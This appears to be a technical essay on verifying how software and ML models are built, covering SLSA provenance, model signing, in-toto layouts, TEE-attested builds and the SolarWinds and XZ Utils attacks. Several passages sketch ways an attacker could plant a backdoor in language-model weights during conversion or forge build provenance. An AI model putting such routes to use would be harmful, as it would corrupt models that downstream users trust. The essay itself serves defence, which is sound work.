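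A tool that stops after the second check has shown only that a valid signature exists for this file. An attacker could copy the volunteer's repository, add code that plants a backdoor in the weights, and run the conversion on the same hosted service. The service would accurately record the build and sign the provenance. The signature, digest and builder checks would all pass, and only the comparison of source repositories would fail.

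An attacker who can start builds in the official repository might build from an unreviewed experimental branch or run the official workflow on different weights. A verifier that checks the repository but ignores the other external parameters would accept both builds. If the attacker's code runs inside the expected workflow with the expected parameters, the build passes even the full list of checks. SLSA acknowledges this limit and recommends that projects also watch for unusual events, such as a package that appears during a failed build.

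The verifier also needs expected values to compare with the provenance, and SLSA suggests three sources for them. The publisher can announce them through a channel that attackers cannot easily change. The package name can be the address of the source repository, as in the Go programming language. Or the verifier can accept the first version it sees and raise an alarm if a later version's provenance differs. This last option is easy to adopt but gives no protection if the first version was malicious.

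A registry can run these checks once, at upload, for all its users. Users who repeat the checks when they download a file are also protected if someone later takes over the registry. Few users could check every dependency as well, so SLSA defines a verification summary attestation, in which a trusted verifier states that it has checked an artifact against a named policy. The summary gives the result, the SLSA levels reached and, optionally, how many dependencies reached each level. Companies can also use summaries to keep their pipelines secret, since customers see the result but not the underlying provenance. This could suit an AI company that doesn't want to reveal its suppliers or training setup.

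Users must still check that a summary refers to the package they asked for. Otherwise an attacker could replace a model with a different one that has a valid summary of its own. Users must also trust the verifier, because a summary offers no protection if the verifier is dishonest or compromised.

### What exists for models

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of signed claims about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's digest. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim states something else about the model, such as its score on a test. The distinction is useful because people often call any signed model "verified", although most model signatures cover only integrity.

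OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is the main format for such signatures. A model often consists of many files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the format lists the digest of every file and covers the whole list with one signature. Separate signatures would make it easy to mix files from different versions. The signer can use an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

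An OMS signature records who signed the files, not how they were made. If the signer used Sigstore from within a workflow, the certificate also identifies the workflow. That is a clue to where the weights came from, but the certificate does not list the inputs. Like Google, the coalition recommends signing as early as possible, and it suggests signing again on publication.

*SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept in Sigstore's model-transparency repository, records how a model's weights were made. It trains a small model on CIFAR10, a standard collection of labelled images, using TensorFlow or PyTorch on GitHub Actions or Google's cloud, and produces SLSA provenance for the result. If someone later finds a vulnerability in a version of PyTorch, a model owner can use the provenance to find which models need retraining.

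As of March 2025, the project covered only small jobs. It left for future work any training that needs accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) or takes many hours, which excludes practically every large language model. It also did not fully support TensorFlow's directory format, partly because the digests in the provenance differed from those that model signing produced for the same files. A conversion like the Qwen example suits a hosted builder better, since a small model can be converted on an ordinary processor.

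OMS signatures and SLSA provenance use the same general format for signed statements, but how to link them remains unsettled. In a GitHub issue, the developer ralphbean asks whether the OMS signature should include the digests of a model's other attestations. The Coalition for Secure AI lists support for signed provenance as a goal for future releases of the OMS software. For now, a consumer who wants to know how a model was made usually needs another document besides the signature, and few publishers supply one.

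Models take longer to check than typical programs because they are larger. In an early Sigstore benchmark, verifying a 14-gigabyte model took 1.8 seconds. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports much slower results for conventional hashing, which reads a file from start to finish on the main processor. It took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters. Hashing parts of the file in parallel is faster, and the paper's GPU version was up to 269 times as fast as its baseline for models. Even the slow method takes far less work than repeating a training run, but a company that loads models constantly may be tempted to skip the check.

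### Trust in the platform

A fair criticism of Level 3 is that it moves trust to the builder's operator without removing it. SLSA itself states that "the trust root moves rather than disappears". Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 means that a consumer has to trust the platform instead of every developer who can influence the pipeline. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that someone else maintains, so the consumer also has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

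The argument for trusting a hosted builder is that a few builders are easier to secure and inspect than thousands of developers' accounts. SLSA provides questions for assessing a builder, such as how many employees can interfere with a build, whether sensitive actions need two people's approval, and how the operator stores its signing keys. But the operator may answer these questions itself, without an outside auditor. SLSA Level 3 does not protect against a malicious administrator at the builder. One successful attack on a popular builder could also affect every project that uses it.

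A hardened builder is a clear improvement on a developer's laptop, but it gives weaker assurance than agreement between independent rebuilders, where those exist. If the build is reproducible, a rebuilder can also check the hardened builder's output.

SLSA's contributors are also drafting a Build Environment track, which would let consumers verify part of what they now take on trust. According to a SLSA draft, the existing Build track assumes full trust in the builder and does not require anyone to verify the build environment. At Level 1 of the new track, signed provenance for the build image, the prepared system on which the build runs, would reveal tampering with the image during distribution. Level 2 would require attestation of how the builder set up the environment, but consumers would still have to trust the software that hosts the machine. Level 3 would use hardware attestation to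 detect tampering by that software too. These levels appear in SLSA's April 2026 draft, but the approved specification, still version 1.2 in June 2026, contains only the Build and Source tracks.

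## In-toto layouts for pipelines of several steps

Provenance from a hosted builder describes one build, but an AI pipeline has several. A valid record for each doesn't show that exactly the intended steps ran, each on the output of the one before. Suppose one server merges fine-tuned weights into a model and another converts the result to GGUF. If an attacker replaces the merged model on shared storage before the conversion, both servers still sign accurate records, but the released model is the attacker's. An attacker could also skip a step, such as a safety test, or add one that alters the weights.

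The *in-toto* paper (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar failure in ordinary software. Attackers broke into the web server of Linux Mint, an operating system, and redirected its downloads to a modified disk image. Every package inside the image had a signature, but nothing verified the image itself, and within hours the attackers controlled about a hundred machines. The paper introduced in-toto, a framework for checking all the steps in a pipeline together.

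### Layouts and links

In-toto has three roles. The project owner writes and signs a layout, a policy that lists the pipeline's steps, who may perform each one, and how files must pass between them. Functionaries are the people or automated systems that perform the steps. The client, either the user or the user's installer, checks the result.

After each step, the functionary signs a link, which records the command, the digests of the input files (the materials) and the digests of the output files (the products). The link also contains byproducts, such as error messages and the command's return value.

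A layout contains an expiry date, the functionaries' public keys, the steps and any inspections, which are commands that the client runs on the delivered files. For each step, it lists the keys that may sign, a threshold (the minimum number of signed links) and artifact rules for the materials and products. It also gives the expected command, but according to the current specification, in-toto (2023), a link that records a different command should only cause a warning. People often vary harmless options, and an attacker with the functionary's key could forge the recorded command anyway.

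The client checks a delivery in this order:

1. Verify the owner's signature on the layout, using a key obtained beforehand, and check that the layout has not expired.
2. For each step, discard links without a valid signature from an authorised functionary, and stop if fewer remain than the threshold.
3. Apply the artifact rules to the materials and products in the links.
4. Run the inspections and apply their artifact rules.

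The in-toto project also publishes the attestation format that SLSA provenance uses, so people sometimes say "in-toto" when no layout is involved. Such an attestation is evidence about an artifact, while a layout is a policy for judging evidence from several steps together. The attestation format is still developed independently of the main in-toto specification, but a future version of that specification will incorporate it, according to in-toto's *Specifications*.

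### A layout for five steps

Suppose a company fine-tunes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and releases the result as a GGUF file. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the base weights stay fixed, and then merges the adapter into the base. The company's layout could have these steps:

| Step | Who signs the link | Materials accepted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch` | Download server | None | `base.safetensors` |
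| `finetune` | Training server | The base weights from `fetch`, and any file in `data/` | `adapter.safetensors` |
| `merge` | Merge server | The base weights from `fetch` and the adapter from `finetune` | `merged.safetensors` |
| `convert` | Conversion server | The merged weights from `merge` | `model.gguf` |
| `package` | Release manager | The GGUF file from `convert` | `release.tar` |

An inspection then unpacks `release.tar` and checks that the GGUF file inside matches the product of `convert`. (The table omits the tokenizer and settings files, which would need rules of their own.)

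For the materials of `convert`, the owner writes three rules:

```
REQUIRE merged.safetensors
MATCH merged.safetensors WITH PRODUCTS FROM merge
DISALLOW *
```

The client queues the files that the conversion server listed as materials, then applies the rules in order. `REQUIRE` checks that the merged weights are in the queue. `MATCH` looks for a file with the same name among the products of `merge` and removes the queued file if the two digests are equal. `DISALLOW *` fails if any files remain in the queue.

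Suppose the merge server produces a file with digest *m*, and an attacker replaces it with a file whose digest is *m′*. The conversion server reads the replacement and records *m′* in its link. The digests differ, so MATCH leaves the file in the queue, and DISALLOW then causes verification to fail. Verification would fail in the same way if an extra step altered the merged weights before conversion. If the attacker skips `convert` and supplies a GGUF file made elsewhere, verification fails because the link for that step is missing.

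All three rules are necessary. Without DISALLOW, the replaced file would pass, because any file left at the end of a rule list is implicitly allowed. In the 2019 paper, a failed MATCH stops verification by itself, so anyone who learned the system from that paper could easily leave out DISALLOW. Without REQUIRE, a link that listed no materials would pass, because the other two rules would have nothing to reject. REQUIRE must come first because MATCH removes the file from the queue.

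The `finetune` rule in the example layout accepts any file in `data/`, so the link records which training data the server used, but the client doesn't check it. Artifact rules compare digests between links and cannot contain a fixed digest, so the layout alone doesn't show that the download server fetched the official Qwen weights. The owner could add an inspection that compares the digest in the `fetch` link with the one the developer published. If the numeric precision of the conversion matters, it also needs an inspection, because a changed command only produces a warning.

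When another organisation performs part of the work, its steps can go in a sublayout, a layout that replaces a single link. For instance, if the company hires a contractor for fine-tuning, the contractor can define and sign a sublayout with its own steps and functionaries. The client verifies the sublayout and then treats it as one step, with the materials of its first step and the products of its last.

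### Thresholds and matching rebuilds

A threshold lets an owner require reproducible builds for chosen steps. If the owner authorises *n* conversion servers and sets the threshold to *k*, the client accepts `convert` only when at least *k* of them have signed links with the same digest for the output file. With a threshold of two out of three, an attacker has to control two servers to get a tampered GGUF file accepted, and the company can still make a release when one server is down.

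Torres-Arias and colleagues describe this arrangement for Debian. Companies, non-profit organisations and universities rebuilt packages and signed links for the results, and an add-on to Debian's package installer checked the links at each installation. An attacker would have had to compromise both Debian's build machines and *k* rebuilders. Many of today's volunteers run rebuilderd, a program that uses the Rust version of in-toto.

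Thresholds above one work only for steps that reproduce exactly, because in-toto compares files bit for bit and, unlike Google's OSS Rebuild, doesn't clean them up first. In the example, `fetch` is the easiest case, since servers in different places can download the same revision and expose a tampered mirror. Liu and Tsai's matching rebuilds suggest that `convert` is a good candidate if every server runs the same release of the converter. `package` works if the archive's timestamps are set to a fixed value. But if two runs of `finetune` give different adapters, the owner has to set the threshold to one and trust the training server.

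Steps without products don't have this difficulty. The specification gives an example in which two people must each run the same tests, and their links need only show that they tested the right files. A company could likewise require two independent safety evaluations of its merged model, even if the scores varied slightly. However, the scores would be byproducts, which the client does not check by default. Unless an inspection reads them, the links show only that two people ran the evaluation, not that the model passed.

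### A gate before each stage

A client normally verifies a layout after the pipeline finishes. By then a company may have spent a lot of money fine-tuning a tampered base model. The in-toto specification permits checks before an individual step but leaves their design to adopters. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" that checks each large language model, dataset or software package before it enters training, fine-tuning or deployment.

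The gate checks two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, training settings, hardware and logs. They are recorded as in-toto attestations, signed through Sigstore and tied to the artifact's digest. Release claims cover the file format, any code embedded in the model, the results of security scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs when it runs.

The gate enforces rules about file formats, verifies signatures and provenance where they exist, and scans the files for malicious code. It can also use reports from runtime monitoring tools. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and writes an audit record. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model with no identified signer, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, so staff can ask for provenance or repackage the weights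 in a safer format. If a trial run in an isolated environment shows the model starting unexpected programs, the gate blocks it.

The claims are tied to digests, so the replaced file in the five-step example would have no valid claims, and a gate in front of the conversion server should catch it. The paper doesn't explain where the gate would get the list of earlier steps a file should have gone through, or the list of who may sign for each step. A layout could supply both.

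The proposal has no test results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to try the gate on a malicious software dependency, harmful files collected from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. They will measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on coverage, so their planned count of false alarms on clean files is just as important. They also plan to measure delays and the work that quarantined files create for staff. They concede that the gate depends on publishers supplying provenance, and that subtle backdoors may need task-specific tests.

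### False links, keys and changing pipelines

Like any signed provenance, a link can be false. An attacker who controls the conversion server can plant a backdoor and still pass every artifact rule by signing a link with the correct input digest and the digest of the backdoored output.

Torres-Arias and colleagues reply that the damage is limited. An attacker with the key for a test step can fake a test but cannot change any files. An attacker with the key for a step that produces files can tamper only with those the rules let that step produce, and the harm depends on where later steps use them. Only the owner's key gives control over the whole pipeline. This argument is stronger for a large software project, where one functionary may only translate the manual, than for the five-step example. In the example, everything in the release comes through a single chain of weights, so an attacker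 who controls any of the servers can corrupt the model.

Inspections can sometimes expose a dishonest functionary. The monitoring company Datadog uses in-toto for the plug-ins it distributes. A developer signs the source code with a hardware key, and automated systems build and sign the package. The customer's software then unpacks the package and checks that the files match those the developer signed, so a compromised build system cannot add code without being detected. The check works because these packages contain their Python source files unchanged. Model conversion rewrites the weights into a different file, so an equivalent inspection would require the client to repeat the conversion, which is a rebuild.

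The client has to get the owner's public key through a channel that attackers cannot alter, and the owner should keep the matching secret key offline. To remove a functionary, the owner publishes a new layout without that functionary's key. But in-toto alone doesn't prevent an attacker from giving clients an older layout that has not yet expired and still includes the key. The specification recommends delivering layouts through The Update Framework (TUF), as Datadog does. TUF is a system for secure software updates that can replace keys and detect outdated files. Shorter expiry periods also help, but the owner then has to use the offline key more often.

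Layouts are also hard to keep up to date. *in-toto Policy*, an experimental redesign by the developer alanssitis, criticizes them as inflexible and tedious to maintain when a pipeline changes. To write one, a person must understand the artifact rules well and often the whole pipeline too, which few people do. If the company in the example added a quantization step after `convert`, the owner would have to write rules for the new step, change those for `package` and the inspection, and sign the layout again. Sublayouts reduce this work because the conversion team can update its own part.

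Computing overhead is a smaller problem. On an ordinary laptop, verification added less than 0.6 seconds to installing each Datadog package, and in-toto's records took up about 19% of the package repository. The size of the records depends on the number of files rather than their size, so the records would be tiny compared with a model made up of a few multi-gigabyte files.

### Use in practice

Datadog has used in-toto in production since 2019, according to NYU Secure Systems Lab's *in-toto moves to the CNCF Incubator* (2022), and the software company SolarWinds adopted it when redesigning its build pipelines after an attack. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts in-toto, promoted it to "graduated" status in April 2025. Its announcement (CNCF, 2025) also mentions Autodesk, which uses related tools to create and store attestations.

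These names are weak evidence of how many organisations use layouts, because lists of adopters usually include users of the attestation format. For example, a 2024 review for CNCF includes npm's package provenance, which uses the format without a layout. alanssitis says very few production layouts exist for newcomers to learn from, and that layouts have been "left behind" as attestations spread.

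Work on combining layouts with SLSA provenance has been slow. SLSA (2023) expected that forthcoming improvements would let owners write layouts that check SLSA provenance and other attestations. In mid-2026, in-toto still described its verifier for such layouts as a prototype. *Harnessing in-toto Attestations for Security and Compliance with Next-Gen Policies* (Melara and Kuppusamy, 2025) reports that users still have trouble writing policies for the attestations they receive, and that the community is redefining how to specify them. An AI team can use a layout today with ordinary links, but if its builders produce only SLSA provenance, the team will probably have to write its own program to compare each step's output with the next step's input.

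## The case for builders inside trusted execution environments

An in-toto layout can show that the conversion server signed its link, but not that the link is true. Similarly, SLSA Level 3 doesn't stop the builder's own administrators from falsifying a build. A builder inside a TEE can solve both problems for a consumer who trusts the hardware but not the build service, its staff or the cloud company whose machines it rents.

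As with other attested builders, the build doesn't have to be deterministic, so developers can deliberately vary its output, which a reproducible build rules out. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that some developers randomise each compiled copy of a program so that an attack tuned to one copy may fail on the next.

### Attestable builds step by step

Hugenroth and colleagues call their design attestable builds. They assume that attackers may control the network or work for the build service or the cloud provider. They also allow for one company running the code repository, the build service and the servers, which makes tampering harder to notice. The build runs in an enclave, their term for a single protected area inside a TEE. If the volunteer moved the Qwen conversion to such a builder, a run would go as follows:

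1. A change to the repository, or a manual request, triggers the build. A control program on the host machine starts a fresh enclave from a public image, so anyone can work out in advance what its measurement should be.
2. A small program called the observer starts inside the enclave. It opens a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps the programs inside it away from the rest of the enclave.
3. A program in the sandbox downloads the repository, including the build instructions, and gives the observer the commit hash, which identifies that exact version. The observer accepts this hash only once, before any code from the repository runs.
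4. The sandbox runs the build instructions, which download the weights and convert them. From this point on, the design treats everything in the sandbox as untrusted.
5. The sandbox reports D, the digest of the converted file.
6. The observer asks the hardware for an attestation that covers the image's measurement, the commit hash and D.
7. The build publishes the file with its attestation, and the control program posts the attestation to a transparency log. The builder then destroys the enclave, so nothing carries over to the next build.

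The consumer checks the hardware's signature and the log entry, then confirms that the measurement matches that of the public image, the commit hash matches the expected one, and D matches the digest of the file they have.

The observer has to record the commit hash before the build starts, because a malicious build could otherwise swap in clean source code and report that code's hash. The output digest can safely come from an untrusted process, because a false digest won't match the file the consumer receives.

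### Why the enclave needs a sandbox

A TEE protects the software inside it from the host machine, but it doesn't protect programs in the same enclave from each other. Its measurement also covers only what loaded at start-up. A builder has to run whatever code a project contains, so without a sandbox, a build script could overwrite the observer's record with the commit hash of a different repository. Because the observer was genuine when it started, the measurement would still be correct, and the hardware would sign the false record.

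A second enclave nested inside the first would separate the two programs more strongly, but current TEEs generally don't support this. The sandbox is ordinary software, so a flaw in it could let a build escape. Hugenroth and colleagues tried two versions of the sandbox. One uses containerd, a common program for running containers. The other uses gVisor, which intercepts every request the build makes to the operating system. gVisor gives stronger protection but slows builds.

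### What it costs

The prototype has fewer than 5,000 lines of code and works with GitHub Actions. Moving a project to it typically means changing fewer than ten lines of the workflow file. The prototype runs on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. Since Amazon both runs the cloud and signs the attestations, users still have to trust their cloud provider. The design would also work on AMD and Intel processors, whose makers sign the attestations instead.

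Hugenroth and colleagues tested the prototype on five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible: iPXE, Hello, GProlog, Scheme48 and Neovim. They also built the Linux kernel and Clang, a large and complex compiler, without modifying the source code or build scripts of either. The remaining four programs were smaller. They ran every build three times and averaged the results, some of which appear below. The times for single programs cover only the compilation step.

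| Program | Ordinary server | Enclave with containerd | Enclave with gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| Linux kernel (compiled with GCC) | 273 s | 279 s | 534 s |
| Neovim | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |
| iPXE | 53 s | 49 s | 196 s |
| XZ Utils | 16 s | 15 s | 69 s |
| Whole set | 82 min | 94 min | 134 min |

Over the whole set, builds took 14% longer in the enclave with containerd and 62% longer with gVisor. (The 62% comes from the measurements; the figure in the paper's introduction is "up to 68%".) Starting the enclave took another 42 seconds on average. Clang accounts for about two-thirds of the total time, so these percentages mostly reflect Clang's build time. Several small programs compiled slightly faster in the enclave, probably because it keeps all its files in memory, but took about four times as long with gVisor.

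Enclave start-up time matters most for small builds. Hello takes about 16 seconds to configure and compile on an ordinary server, less than half the time needed to start the enclave. A build service could avoid this delay by keeping a few enclaves running.

The comparison somewhat understates the slowdown for a team that doesn't yet use a sandbox, because the ordinary server also ran its builds in one. Without a sandbox, Clang compiled in 47 minutes, so such a team's build time would rise by about 35% with containerd and 70% with gVisor. The price is still modest. The machine used for the smaller programs cost about $0.34 an hour, plus charges for fast storage, while GitHub charged $0.96 an hour for a four-core machine. All the test programs were compiled software, so the figures are weak evidence about converting a model, where reading and writing large files may take most of the time.

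### What the proof assumes

Hugenroth and colleagues also checked their design with Tamarin, a tool that searches a model of a security protocol for possible attacks. They considered four kinds of attack: altering the source code, altering the output, altering the enclave's image, and passing off a copied repository as the original. For each kind, Tamarin found an attack when they left out the relevant check, but none after they added it.

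For the source code, let c be the code that the builder receives and t the commit hash that the observer records. Without the check, Tamarin finds a run in which

digest(c) ≠ t

With the check, digest(c) = t provably holds in every run the model allows. An attacker who alters the code on its way to the builder will therefore cause a visible mismatch.

The proof assumes that the TEE is sound, that its attestations are genuine and that nobody can tamper with the transparency log unnoticed. It also assumes that people perform the required checks. For example, a copied repository can still get a valid attestation, and Tamarin rules out that attack only if the original developer compares the log entry with a trusted reference. The proof covers the protocol, not the prototype's code, so the prototype could still have a bug that lets a build escape the sandbox.

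The paper proposes an SLSA Build Level 4, which a project could reach with either an attestable or a reproducible build. SLSA has instead put hardware attestation in its draft Build Environment track. Giving both methods the same level would hide how much they differ in whom the user has to trust.

### Kettle's evidence format

An attestation from the prototype contains a few digests that require custom software to interpret. Kettle, which Arko and Asad develop at Confidential.ai, puts its evidence in SLSA's provenance format, so existing tools can read it. Their paper describes the design but reports no speed measurements.

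Kettle starts by computing a digest for every declared input. The list includes the Git commit, the compilers and build tools, and each dependency named in the project's lockfile, a file that gives the exact version and digest of every library the project uses. Kettle then arranges these digests in a fixed order and combines them in a Merkle tree. For four inputs with digests a, b, c and d, and leaving out some markers for length, the top of the tree is

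root = digest(digest(a ‖ b) ‖ digest(c ‖ d))

A company can use the tree to prove that a build included one particular library without listing the others. To prove that c was an input, it reveals c, d and digest(a ‖ b). An auditor can compute the root from these three values but learns nothing about the inputs behind a and b.

After the build, Kettle writes a provenance document P, which contains the root, the digests of the outputs, and a random number supplied by whoever requested the build. It then asks the hardware for an attestation in which

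report data = digest(P) ‖ random number

The report data field holds 64 bytes, and each part takes up half. Because the hardware signs the report, the virtual machine doesn't need its own signing key, which an attacker could steal.

The consumer checks that the hardware's signature is valid and that the measurement belongs to a Kettle release they accept. They then compute the digest of P, compare it with the one in the report, and look up the artifact's digest in P. As with other SLSA provenance, they still have to compare the repository and parameters with the values they expect.

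### What a missing sandbox permits

Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox. Arko and Asad list one as future work, along with a filter on the requests a build can make to the operating system. They still say Kettle meets SLSA Level 3, which requires the builder to keep customers' build steps from interfering with the provenance. Their reason is that the program that starts each build runs in a separate virtual machine. But they also say that Kettle assembles the provenance inside the same virtual machine that runs the build.

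Suppose an attacker submits their own repository to a genuine Kettle machine. The repository's build script waits until Kettle has recorded the inputs, then gains control of the virtual machine and replaces the provenance. The forged provenance lists the volunteer's repository and the official Qwen weights, with the digest of a backdoored GGUF file. The script doesn't need the hardware's signing key, because it only has to request a report as Kettle would. The measurement is correct and the digests match, so the backdoored file passes every check, including the comparison of repositories.

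Arko and Asad write that the cryptographic chain holds without the extra layers. That is true against the machine's operator, whom the TEE keeps out, but not against an attacker who can run code in the build and get enough privileges to alter Kettle. Until Kettle has a sandbox, consumers should also ask for the publisher's own signature on the file, which the attacker in this example could not supply.

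### Which inputs the record covers

Even a perfectly isolated observer doesn't evaluate the inputs it records, and it can miss inputs that the build fetches itself. Systems differ in which inputs they cover. The table includes TEE Compile, an earlier Automata Network system that AWS (2024) presents in a tutorial.

| Input | Attestable builds | Kettle | TEE Compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and build instructions | Git commit hash | Git commit hash and a digest of the file tree | Digest of the source |
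| Libraries | Only through digests in the source, such as those in a lockfile | Separate digest for each library | Only through the lockfile |
| Compiler | Part of the measured image | Separate digest for each tool | Part of the measured image |

TEE Compile shows how a lockfile can protect a build from its host. The enclave has no internet connection, so the untrusted host downloads the libraries and copies them in. If the host alters a library, the library's digest no longer matches the lockfile and the build fails. If the host alters the lockfile as well, the digest of the source changes, and anyone who checks the attestation report can see the change.

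However, lockfiles normally list software libraries, and a conversion script often downloads the model weights itself. If the script requests the latest revision of Qwen, the commit hash and the measurement are the same whichever weights it receives. Hugenroth and colleagues let builds use the internet and route the traffic through the untrusted host. An attacker who can impersonate the download server could therefore supply altered weights, and the attestation would still be valid. They call attestable builds hermetic in the sense that the builder's machine can't accidentally influence the output, even though the builds have network access.

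The volunteer can fix this with the same digest check as on a hosted builder. If the conversion script contains the expected digest, the commit hash covers the weights indirectly. Kettle similarly requires developers of projects without a lockfile to supply their own list of inputs and digests. In its simpler mode, Kettle downloads the listed inputs and then disconnects the network, although kernel-level disconnection is also still to come. In a stricter mode, the inputs are part of the virtual machine's image, so the hardware measures them at start-up. This makes the image larger, which could be inconvenient for a model of hundreds of gigabytes.

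Git's default hash function, SHA-1, is another weak point, because researchers have found two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. An attacker might prepare a harmless and a malicious version of a repository that share a commit hash. Kettle makes this harder by also recording the digest of the file tree, and Arko and Asad plan to add a stronger digest for each file.

If a pinned library turns out to contain a backdoor, developers can at least search the transparency log for every artifact whose build used it, as Hugenroth and colleagues note. Their sandbox can also keep an attested log of all network traffic during a build, which would help investigators find undeclared downloads.

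### Building from private source

Many companies don't want to show their code or training data to a build service. In Kettle's basic mode, the host can read the source code before it passes it to the virtual machine. An optional mode avoids this by making the virtual machine prove what it is before it receives anything:

1. The customer sends a random number, N, with the request. The host starts a virtual machine and enters N in a field that the hardware includes in all of that machine's attestations.
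2. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys for an encrypted connection. It returns the public key, K, and an attestation whose report data is digest(K ‖ N).
3. The customer checks the hardware's signature, the measurement, N and K. If they are all correct, the customer sends the source code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

The build then continues as usual and produces a second attestation for the provenance. The host can't reuse an old attestation because N is new, and it can't substitute its own key and read the traffic because the report data covers K. Arko and Asad warn that some information may still leak through side channels, such as the timing of the processor's memory accesses.

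This protects the company's secrets but does little for its customers. They can learn that a program came from source code with a certain digest, but they can't read that source, so they have to take the developer's word that it contains no backdoor.

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes a second program, the auditor, which also runs in a TEE. It takes the same private source code as the builder, runs a set of tests on it and publishes the results. Let s be the digest of the source code, b the digest of the build settings and m the measurement of the finished program. The two programs issue hardware-signed certificates with these contents:

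build certificate: (s, b, m)

audit certificate: (s, b, test settings, test results)

The audit certificate also contains a digest of any private supporting material, such as a mathematical proof that the program has some property. A customer checks that genuine builder and auditor programs issued the certificates, which is possible because anyone can inspect those two programs. The customer then confirms that s and b are the same in both certificates and that the running service reports the measurement m. If so, the customer knows that the service was built from source code that got those test results, without having seen the source code or the program. A developer can't pair a clean program's audit with a different program's build, because the values of s won't match.

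For a model with private weights, s would be the digest of the weights, and the auditor would run a benchmark on them. One of Imamura's examples is a test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Running the benchmark requires a GPU that supports TEEs. No builder is needed, because the auditor tests the finished weights. The customer connects to an open-source server in a TEE. The server computes the digest of the weights it loads and includes it in its attestation, and the customer checks that the audit certificate contains the same digest. If the company audits the original weights but serves a quantized version, the digests will differ, so it should audit the version it serves.

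An audit certificate only shows that a specific test gave a specific result. A developer can run many tests and publish only the good results, so Imamura advises customers to specify in advance which tests and settings they require. An audit of the source code alone doesn't cover the libraries that the program uses, and an audit that includes them has to examine the same versions as the build uses. Some properties are harder to test than others. A proof checker can establish that a program meets a formal specification, but a benchmark can't rule out a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

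Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it, could in principle replace the trusted hardware, but Imamura considers them too slow for whole software builds or audits that need a GPU.

Imamura has tested only a small part of the system. The proof of concept runs an auditor in Intel SGX, an older type of TEE that protects a single program. The auditor checks the syntax of a Python script and scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security flaws. The hardware then signs a report that covers the results and the script's digest. The proof of concept does not include a builder, a model or the customer's side of the check.

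## What each method stopped in real attacks

To get malware onto a user's machine, an attacker has to pass whatever check that user relies on. If the user relies on independent rebuilders, the attacker must put the malware into the source that everyone builds, or take over the publisher and enough of the rebuilders. If the user relies on signed provenance from a hosted builder, running code inside the right build can be enough. If the user relies on a hardware-attested builder, the attacker needs malicious source code, an input that the record doesn't cover, or a flaw in the TEE or the software inside it. In the 2026 attacks on npm, the malicious packages carried signed provenance. Any verdict on SolarWinds or XZ Utils is a judgement about what a method would have done.

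### SolarWinds: clean source, altered build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. According to Krebs on Security (2021), intruders put test code in an October 2019 Orion update to see whether they could alter the product unnoticed. By February 2020 they were inserting a real backdoor. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis of a SolarWinds build server, describes malware that watched for Orion to compile and then replaced one of its source files. The malware also had safeguards against breaking the build, which might have alerted the developers.

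The source code in the repository never changed, so reviewers could not have detected the attack there. SolarWinds signed the altered program and sent it to customers as a normal update. The signature was genuine, but trusting it also meant trusting the build server to compile the code it had received. Hugenroth and colleagues note that only forensic inspection of the build machines revealed the malicious change.

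A rebuild of Orion on a clean machine would have produced a program without the backdoor, and its digest would have differed from that of the released version. But the mismatch would have been evidence of tampering only if Orion's build was already deterministic. Orion is also closed source, so only SolarWinds or an auditor with access to the code could have done the rebuild.

In response to the attack, SolarWinds announced a new build process that aims to make builds reproducible. The company's *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) describes a plan to build every artifact in parallel on several duplicates of the build system and check that the results are bit-for-bit identical. The paper calls these "consensus-attested builds". Because the duplicates share a design, an intruder who finds a way into one may be able to enter them all.

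Provenance at SLSA Level 2 would have helped less, because the build service would have signed a record of the correct source version while the malware compiled a different file. Level 3 requires a fresh environment for each build, which would have removed malware that waits on a build machine. The intruders would then have had to take over the service that creates those environments, and Level 3 doesn't protect against an attacker who controls that service.

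Hugenroth and colleagues believe that attestable builds would have prevented the attack or made it much harder, because a modified build image would have changed the measurement or made the attestation fail. This is convincing for the attack as it happened, since malware on the host can't reach into an enclave and would have had to be added to the enclave's image. Someone would still have had to compare the measurement with a value the intruders couldn't alter, and the intruders had been working on the company's systems for months. They might instead have put the backdoor in the repository, which would have passed the hardware's check but left a change for reviewers to find.

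### XZ Utils: a file that was not in the repository

In 2024 investigators uncovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on many Linux systems. The backdoor could let attackers into vulnerable servers running OpenSSH, a program for remote login. In many older projects, a maintainer generates some build files by hand and packs them with the source code in a release archive, or tarball. Linux distributions then build their packages from this archive. The attacker's archive for XZ Utils contained a malicious build file that was missing from the public repository.

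Rebuilding from the same archive in the same environment would have reproduced the backdoor, and the matching digests would have been falsely reassuring. A rebuild from the repository would have left out the malicious file and given a different result. But Hugenroth and colleagues point out that the generated files are likely to differ between machines anyway, so a mismatch could easily have seemed harmless. To make rebuilding useful here, the project would have had to treat the archive as an artifact and make its creation reproducible too.

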